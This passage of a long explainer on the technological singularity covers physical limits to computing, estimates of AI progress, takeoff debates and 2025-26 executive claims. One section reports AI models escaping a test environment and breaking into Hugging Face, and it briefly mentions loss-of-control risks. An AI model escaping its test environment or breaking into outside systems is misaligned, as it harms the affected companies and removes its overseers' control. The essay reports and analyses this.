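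They started from Landauer's limit, which they give as 4 × 10^-21 joules. (This is kT without the factor of ln 2, but the slip makes little difference to such a rough estimate.) Random heat would often flip a transistor working at this minimum, so they judged that reliable switching needs ten to a hundred times more energy. Even a very simple 4-bit multiplication switches about 30 transistors, and a realistic design might switch 3,000. Each switch also has to charge the wire that carries the result, and in modern chips the wires probably use more energy than the transistors.

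Their central estimate of the limit for conventional chips was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much work, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieved. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times is quite plausible. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, and conventional chips would reach the limit in the mid-2040s.

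Estimates like this can be wrong because engineers change the technology. In the early 2000s the chip industry projected in its roadmap that leakage, the current that escapes through transistors that are switched off, would soon account for most of a processor's power. This didn't happen, and by 2014 leakage was less than 2 per cent of a processor's energy use, according to one study. Manufacturers were also adopting the FinFET, a new transistor shape that leaks far less. Ho and colleagues count FinFETs as conventional but exclude carbon nanotubes and optical connections, so their ceiling depends partly on which technologies they chose to include.

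Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chips were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. If they also became 207 times more energy-efficient, computing would be a little over 2,000 times cheaper, and any further reduction would have to come from cheaper electricity.

### How much room is left?

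Better chips are only one way to improve AI. Forethought estimated how much room remains for three kinds of progress. It measured that room in effective compute, which counts gains in software efficiency as extra computing power.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Doublings | How Forethought arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | 40 | Matching the efficiency of human learning, then improving on it |
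| Chip technology | 10^6 | 20 | Landauer's limit, with ten erasures per operation |
| Chip production on Earth | 10^5 | 17 | A hundred times AI's present share of electricity, and 3,000 times as much energy from solar power |
| Chip production in space | A further 10^9 | 30 | Capturing all the energy that the Sun emits |

The software figure is the largest and the least well supported. Forethought assumed that a person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10^24 operations and that training GPT-6, a model that did not yet exist, would take 10^29. Matching human learning would therefore cut the operations needed by a factor of 10^5. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might cut them by another factor of 10^4 to 10^10, and the table gives the middle of the resulting range. The training figure was a projection, and nobody knows how useful one operation in a computer is compared with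 one in a brain. No law of physics sets this limit as Landauer's principle does for chips. Forethought calls the work a rough research note.

Without space, the estimates multiply to 10^23. In the companion paper, Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years it has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute to produce an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, a factor of 10^23 would be enough for seven or eight such improvements. People disagree about whether eight of them would lead to something incomprehensible or just to a very good AI model, and estimates of physical limits can't resolve that disagreement.

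Forethought also left out everything that people might do to stop the growth, such as governments refusing to let anyone cover much of the Earth with solar panels. The estimates are therefore upper limits, and progress could level off far below them because of regulation or because research became too difficult.

### Twenty doublings

A millionfold margin is only 20 doublings. How long they last depends on the feedback. The table compares a steady doubling time of two years with the four-year example, first without delay and then with six months of fabrication for each doubling.

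| Room for improvement | Doublings | Steady pace | Halving intervals | Halving intervals with fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-fold | 7.6 | 15 years | 3.98 years | 7.8 years |
| Millionfold | 20 | 40 years | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 14 years |
| 10^12 | 40 | 80 years | Just under 4 years | 24 years |
| 10^23 | 76 | 153 years | Just under 4 years | 42 years |

A higher ceiling makes progress last much longer if improvements come at a steady pace, but if each interval is half the last, raising the ceiling from a million to 10^23 adds only two minutes. Hawkins's "a bit faster" could therefore mean reaching the same plateau in 4 years instead of 40, or in 14 if every generation had to wait for a factory.

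A defender of the saturation argument could reply that progress would slow down well before the ceiling, as easy improvements ran out. It probably would. Suppose that the first ten doublings follow the halving pattern, and that each one after that takes twice as long as the one before. The tenth takes about a day and a half, the eleventh about three days, and the twentieth four years, for a total of 12 years. This slowdown would stretch out the end of the jump more than the beginning. The last two doublings would take six years, but designs would already have improved about 260,000-fold in the six years before that.

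A physical limit would prevent a jump to superintelligence only if it were close to the human level, and Chalmers gives much the same reply to objections of this kind. Energy efficiency gives some idea of how much room there is above the brain. If a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations over about thirty years, the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. It uses about 20 watts, so it performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit is about 600,000 times higher if each operation requires ten bit erasures, as Forethought assumes. Nordhaus's estimate of the brain's computing power is a thousand times larger, which would reduce the margin to 600-fold. That is still a lot of room, although a machine that performs more operations per joule is not necessarily more intelligent.

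More distant limits also give progress more time to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues consider it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years, partly because fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total stock of brains, in days. At one doubling a day, AI would use up the margin of 10^23 in 11 weeks. They present this rate as a theoretical maximum and acknowledge that computer chips may be harder to reproduce than flies.

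One of their scenarios is closer to what Hawkins had in mind. AI improves its own software very quickly, but the gains slow down after a factor of about a thousand, equal to one GPT-sized improvement. Progress speeds up again only once AI has also automated chip design and production. In the meantime, people might believe that AI had reached its final plateau, although only the software had levelled off.

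### Would a plateau make the future predictable?

If technology stops improving at limits that physicists already know, a forecaster could describe that endpoint without predicting the confusing period before it. Drexler developed a method for this that he calls exploratory engineering. The blog post *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes his definition of it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaving aside the consequences of human actions. His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out what rockets could do decades before anyone reached space.

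Drexler bases the method on a difference between science and engineering. Nobody can predict the content of a scientific discovery, because that would mean already knowing it. Before the Voyager probes reached Saturn, scientists could predict how sharp the pictures of its rings would be, but not what the pictures would show. Engineers also don't need exact answers. The designer of a suspension bridge doesn't have to know exactly how much stress a cable is under or how much would break it, as long as the first is safely below the second.

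Drexler uses Leonardo da Vinci to show what the method can and can't do. Leonardo understood levers and geometry, so his design for ball bearings was sound, though people didn't use them for some three hundred years. He had no science of aerodynamics, and his flying machines could never have worked. He still correctly believed that flying machines were possible, because he had seen birds. But nobody in his time knew enough about electricity to recognize that radio or electronic computers were possible. Drexler thinks people today are better placed because they know the laws that govern ordinary matter, but he accepts that they can foresee only a few of the technologies those laws allow.

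The method works best alongside the physical limits, because a detailed design gives a lower bound on what technology can do and a physical limit gives an upper bound. For computers that erase bits, mature technology should fall between the 200-fold improvement that conventional chips may allow and the three-millionfold improvement that Landauer's limit allows. That range spans about 14 doublings, and reversible computing could raise the upper figure. The range is useful for ruling out some outcomes, but it is too wide for planning a chip factory.

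A plateau would also weaken the speed argument for unpredictability. Once new generations of technology stopped arriving, forecasters could again predict hardware further ahead, though not how it would be used. Piano design has changed little since the late nineteenth century, but nobody in 1890 could have predicted the music that people would play on pianos in the twentieth century. A superintelligence could likewise keep finding new uses for machines that no longer improved.

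In *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2013) claims only that the method can answer a limited range of questions about the potential of physical technology, which doesn't include what people or machines will choose to build. In *Engines of Creation* he imagined a "genie machine", an AI system with assemblers, energy and materials that would produce whatever its owner asked for. Physical law limits a one-megawatt computer of the ordinary, bit-erasing kind to about 3 × 10^25 operations a second, but that limit is the same whether the owner asks for a medicine or a weapon.

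## How has the idea been renamed and reused?

According to AISafety.info, writers used the word "singularity" inconsistently, and researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, no longer use it much. They write instead about takeoff, intelligence explosions and transformative AI, which are names for parts of the same idea. In 2025 and 2026 the heads of several technology companies revived the word, announcing that the singularity was near or had already arrived.

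When writers used the word "singularity," readers couldn't tell which claim they were making. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky sorted the field into three schools of thought. The word also had emotional and historical baggage, much of it religious, and the software engineer Grady Booch complained that there was too much of it for a rational discussion.

### The comparison with religion

The British philosopher John Gray argues that the singularity echoes apocalyptic myths, in which one event interrupts history and remakes the world. Many Christians, for example, have expected history to end in a sudden transformation, after which the faithful will live for ever. Kurzweil's version is the most similar, because he hopes to live until technology can extend his life indefinitely. Critics call the idea "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief that God will lift believers into heaven before the world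 ends.

In the discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, the science-fiction writer David Brin described a longer tradition behind the idea. He wrote that for most of history people sought a higher state of being through prayer, good behaviour or mental discipline. More recently, some had begun to expect it from knowledge and skill, a hope he called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics and the nuclear enthusiasts of the 1950s who promised energy too cheap to meter. He noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society.

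Brin still thought a singularity was very likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and he believed only rapid growth in wisdom could save people from them. His argument gives a reason to hope for a singularity but not to expect one, and is a good example of the habit he had just described.

Anders Sandberg complained that the claim of unpredictability ends inquiry. He compared people who rely on it to believers who close a discussion by calling something the will of God. He also thought it was easy to see the singularity as destiny, and that this made people feel helpless. Both effects would be harmful even if a singularity were coming.

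An idea can resemble a myth and still be true. People told stories about flying men long before there were aircraft, and about fire from heaven destroying cities long before there were nuclear weapons. The comparison is more useful as a warning about testimony. If people enjoy believing that they live at the turning point of history, many will believe it whether or not the evidence is good, so the number of believers is very weak evidence for a forecaster. The belief's appeal doesn't affect the returns to AI research, however. The comparison also fits some versions of the idea badly. Solomonoff's equations, for example, have nothing to do with eternal life.

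### The Singularity Institute changes its name

Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and from 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis meanwhile started Singularity University, which taught executives and students about fast-moving technologies. Singularity University took over the conference in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

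The stated reason for the change was the confusion of names, and the institute went on working on the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky published his long paper on its "microeconomics" the same year. The confusion also involved a difference in outlook, since Kurzweil was optimistic, while Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion would probably go badly unless researchers solved some hard problems first.

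### One project or many?

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated takeoff at length in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could build an AI that improved itself and overtook the rest of the world very quickly, perhaps within weeks. Hanson expected many organisations to make many small innovations and to buy or copy one another's, so that the whole economy would speed up together. The debate is the best-known source of "FOOM", a nickname for hard takeoff that may imitate the sound of something suddenly expanding.

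AISafety.info points out that Yudkowsky and Hanson both eventually expected very fast change. They disagreed about whether it would be concentrated in one project or spread across many. People can partly check this before any superintelligence exists by tracking the leading project's advantage, which should grow as its AI improves if Yudkowsky was right, but stay small if Hanson was right, because useful methods spread.

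The evidence so far favours Hanson. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2026 estimate that openly released models were only four months behind the best closed ones. But the same lead would matter much more during an explosion. If a company passes some threshold four months before its rivals and then progresses ten times as fast, by the time they reach the threshold it will have made as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace.

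Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about the mechanism. AISafety.info reports that he now thinks ordinary improvement by people may produce large leaps in ability before recursive self-improvement begins. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, describes a related possibility, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities quickly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. Neither version needs the feedback loop, so evidence that the loop is weak would not count against either.

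### Takeoff in doubling times

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that could be applied using economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

"Slow" is a misleading word for this. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes more than 23 years to double. If output instead followed a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2050, it would double from 2042 to 2046, again by 2048, and again by 2049. The four-year doubling would end two years before the one-year doubling began, so even this runaway growth would count as slow. According to AISafety.info, Christiano considered an intelligence explosion very likely despite predicting a slow takeoff.

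His main argument was that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. If the better one could transform the economy in a year, the slightly worse one should already have had large effects. This is convincing if many companies are competing and can put their systems to work quickly. It is weaker if a small improvement can turn an AI that needs constant help into one that needs none, or if companies use their new systems only internally.

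The definition also has a practical flaw: nobody can apply it with certainty until output has doubled in one year, and by then the answer may be of little use. Before that, a world heading for a fast takeoff could look the same as one in which nothing unusual was about to happen.

A slow takeoff need not be safe either. In September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk. World output was then nowhere near doubling in four years. His definition of a slow takeoff concerns economic growth, and people could lose control of AI systems before those systems had much effect on growth.

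### Definitions by effect

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than by how intelligent it is. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many specialised programs could together meet this definition without any of them being a superintelligence, while a superintelligence that was never let out of a laboratory might not meet it.

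The definition covers what most people care about, but it doesn't specify how soon anyone would notice. The industrial revolution had been under way for decades before people gave it that name. Researchers who want an earlier signal usually base their definition on a change in the speed of progress instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought in March 2025, considers a century's worth of technological progress happening in a few years. The paper is mostly about the decisions people would have to make in that time, such as how to deal with new weapons or whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. Those decisions would be just as urgent if progress later levelled off.

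In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave machine-learning researchers an argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. It asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53 per cent of respondents put the chance at 50 per cent or more. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, describes this as the chance of an explosion, but a respondent could accept the argument and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all the research. In a survey several years earlier, 50 per cent of researchers thought the argument at least as likely as not to be broadly correct, so the arrival of ChatGPT in between seems to have changed few minds about it.

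### The word comes back

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a six-word story online: "near the singularity; unclear which side". He explained that it could refer to how hard it is to know when the critical moment of takeoff happens. That June he published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", and over the following sixteen months other executives made similar announcements. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) and *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) collect most of them. The last is a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) contains the text. The table lists the main statements and the older claim that each most resembles.

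| Speaker | Date and occasion | Statement | Closest older claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | June 2025, "The Gentle Singularity" | The takeoff has started | Fast change, with superintelligence still to come |
| Elon Musk | January 2026, and a post on X on 22 July 2026 | We are in the singularity | Undefined, probably fast change |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026, after the Google I/O conference | Humanity is in the "foothills" | None yet; the singularity is still ahead |
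| Sam Altman | July 2026, on the *Relentless* podcast | We are in the singularity | Fast change |
| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | August 2026, letter to investors | The world entered it on 1 January | Fast change in the economy |
| Jack Clark | 17 October 2026, lecture at the IMF meeting in Bangkok | It began this year | Fast change in science |

Shivam reports that Hassabis used the phrase after Google I/O on 20 May, while Kahn reports that he used it on a Stanford University podcast. He may have used it twice. He was more cautious than the others, and Shivam adds that he described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

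Altman claimed less in his essay than its title suggests. He wrote that AI was helping researchers build better AI, but called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, distinct from a system that rewrites its own code without help. He also wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". Vinge's followers use that phrase for a limit on what people can foresee, but Altman went on to describe what he expected in the 2030s, so he seems to have meant a point of no return.

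A year later he said on the podcast that the singularity would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", which contradicts the claim that its aftermath can't be predicted. He also described progress as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. But an exponential curve has no singularity, and it is hard to "enter" a change that has no tipping point.

Altman's remark probably drew more attention for its timing than for its content. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) puts the break-in directly under its headline.

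Musk gave no definition. *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that his July post replied to another user's list of recent events, which included the Hugging Face attack and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. These events are signs of rapid progress, but they don't show that machines had surpassed people in general or had started to improve themselves.

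### Stripe's date and Clark's lecture

The Collison brothers, who founded the online payments company Stripe, chose the oddest date. Vinge expected that even after a soft takeoff was over, people might still be arguing about when it began, yet the brothers' letter gives a single day. It also says that Stripe has been "operating on that basis" since then, so the date may mark a change in the company's planning more than an event in the world. The brothers called the word "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

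Stripe told Kahn that the number of American companies formed through its Atlas service had more than doubled from January, and that new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year, its biggest jump ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median 2025 business had earned at the same stage. Kahn also cites an analysis of census data in which one-person firms rose by 20 per cent while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat.

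These numbers are striking for one year, but a company that serves internet businesses would see the effects of AI earlier and more strongly than most. Some of the new one-person firms may also be doing work that employees used to do elsewhere. A single jump can't show that growth will keep accelerating. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July figures are better evidence about that. They cover the whole American economy and show productivity growth close to normal.

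Clark's lecture contains the clearest definition of the group. He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and said there was now convincing evidence that it had begun. He quoted Vinge's sentence about what happens "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", but his own definition leaves out greater-than-human intelligence. By his standard, a singularity could begin with machines that were worse than people at many things if they were good enough at research.

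His evidence doesn't quite match even this definition. He pointed to AI's contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had used AI to design from scratch, and systems that can operate laboratory equipment remotely. He called these the first signs that AI "may be capable of doing science at the frontier". He was announcing the start of the change, but he still expected its defining feature, a faster pace of science as a whole, "in the coming years".

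Mathematics comes closest to what he described. In October OpenAI published 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs, so people in one field are struggling to keep up. The results would be stronger evidence of lasting acceleration if mathematicians could use them to reach the next ones sooner.

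All the speakers except the Collisons lead or helped to found companies that build AI, and Stripe profits from the businesses that AI creates. Clark acknowledged his own role, calling himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it. The statements in the table are mostly about acceleration, as Ulam's conversation with von Neumann was. No one claims in them that superintelligence already exists or that the future has become unknowable.

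### The September 2026 paper

Nineteen days before his lecture, Clark had co-authored a paper with a stricter definition and a more cautious conclusion. Its 22 authors, Chan and colleagues, include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances "into months or less". They focus on software, the fastest of the three loops that Davidson and colleagues distinguish.

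They say that the explosion has not begun. In their view, the productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold", though the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They rely on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so on this point the paper adds the agreement of prominent people but very little new data.

Chan and colleagues then estimate that if AI could do all the research as well as experts, at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. At the current pace of efficiency gains, this AI workforce could then grow a hundredfold in months or years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

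The workforce would still face four obstacles:

- *Diminishing returns.* Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed there and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.
- *Computing and data.* Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the software loop. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028, although models can learn from their own attempts in fields where a computer can check the answers.
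- *Tasks that are hard to automate.* An economic model suggests that fast enough automation of the other tasks could make up for these, but no data show which tasks they will be.
- *Slow processes.* The paper has no direct evidence on how much long training runs would hold progress back.

Chan and colleagues state that the tenfold figure depends on assuming that the other three obstacles do not matter. They describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, and they are also unsure about the consequences. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it surpassed humans at everything else, and even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much if experiments and supply chains remained slow.

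Their definition doesn't require anything to become infinite, so it avoids an objection raised by Ord (2026). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because the time each round of the feedback loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, which any fixed delay prevents. Even with such a delay, years of progress could still fit into months if each round brought a large enough gain.

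The companies hold much of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report how much of the research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, also mentions that governments could limit how fast AI's abilities grow.

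More data may not settle the argument. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off. The experts started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same figures could fit several of their views. If AI did 90 per cent of the work and progress stayed steady, one expert could conclude that the feedback was weak, and another that the remaining 10 per cent was slowing progress and would soon be automated too. They would at least make different predictions about what would happen once it was.

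### What the sceptics deny

The executives' critics mostly accept that AI is advancing quickly. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said Roman Yampolskiy, whose proof about unpredictability treats superintelligence as essential. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed. Shivam reports that Russell pointed to Altman's forecast that AI could be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If AI is still more than a year from doing that much of the research, runaway self-improvement can hardly have begun.

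Release dates are a poor measure of how much AI models improve, because companies choose what to call a new model. Trends in the dates can also be short-lived. Shivam cites dates compiled by Forbes, in which the gap between Anthropic's leading models fell from 444 days to 186 and then to 73, each about 0.4 times the one before. If that had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within the next seven weeks. Instead, the gap averaged about 60 days across 2026.

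Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects that the executives never define the singularity. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tries several definitions and finds that none has been met. People have not merged with computers, and no machine far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. He adds that people could still switch the systems off, and that a person at OpenAI started the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, with the usual safeguards turned down.

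Marcus is right about the definitions he tries, though Clark did later define the word in a way that makes a singularity much easier to reach. Marcus's argument about control is less reassuring than he suggests. He says that greed is the main reason people don't switch the systems off, and a competitive race could make that reason last. His other evidence is that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are hiring again. This counts against a sudden transformation of the economy, but it is little evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research.

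Some critics expect a singularity to involve machines with their own goals or desires, which Good's original argument does not require. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, said that a genuine singularity would partly consist of AI setting its own goals, and the economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems "do not want anything". But a machine that designs better machines because its owners told it to could still set off an intelligence explosion, and the owners would have strong commercial reasons to give that instruction.

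Nick Bostrom took a position between the executives and their critics. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought current systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as they work. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing these systems to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, because someone who crosses the event horizon notices nothing unusual and may not know when it happened.

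That comparison works for a point of no return, which people might well pass without noticing. It works less well for the newer definitions, because a company that keeps proper records would notice if a year's progress began to take five weeks.
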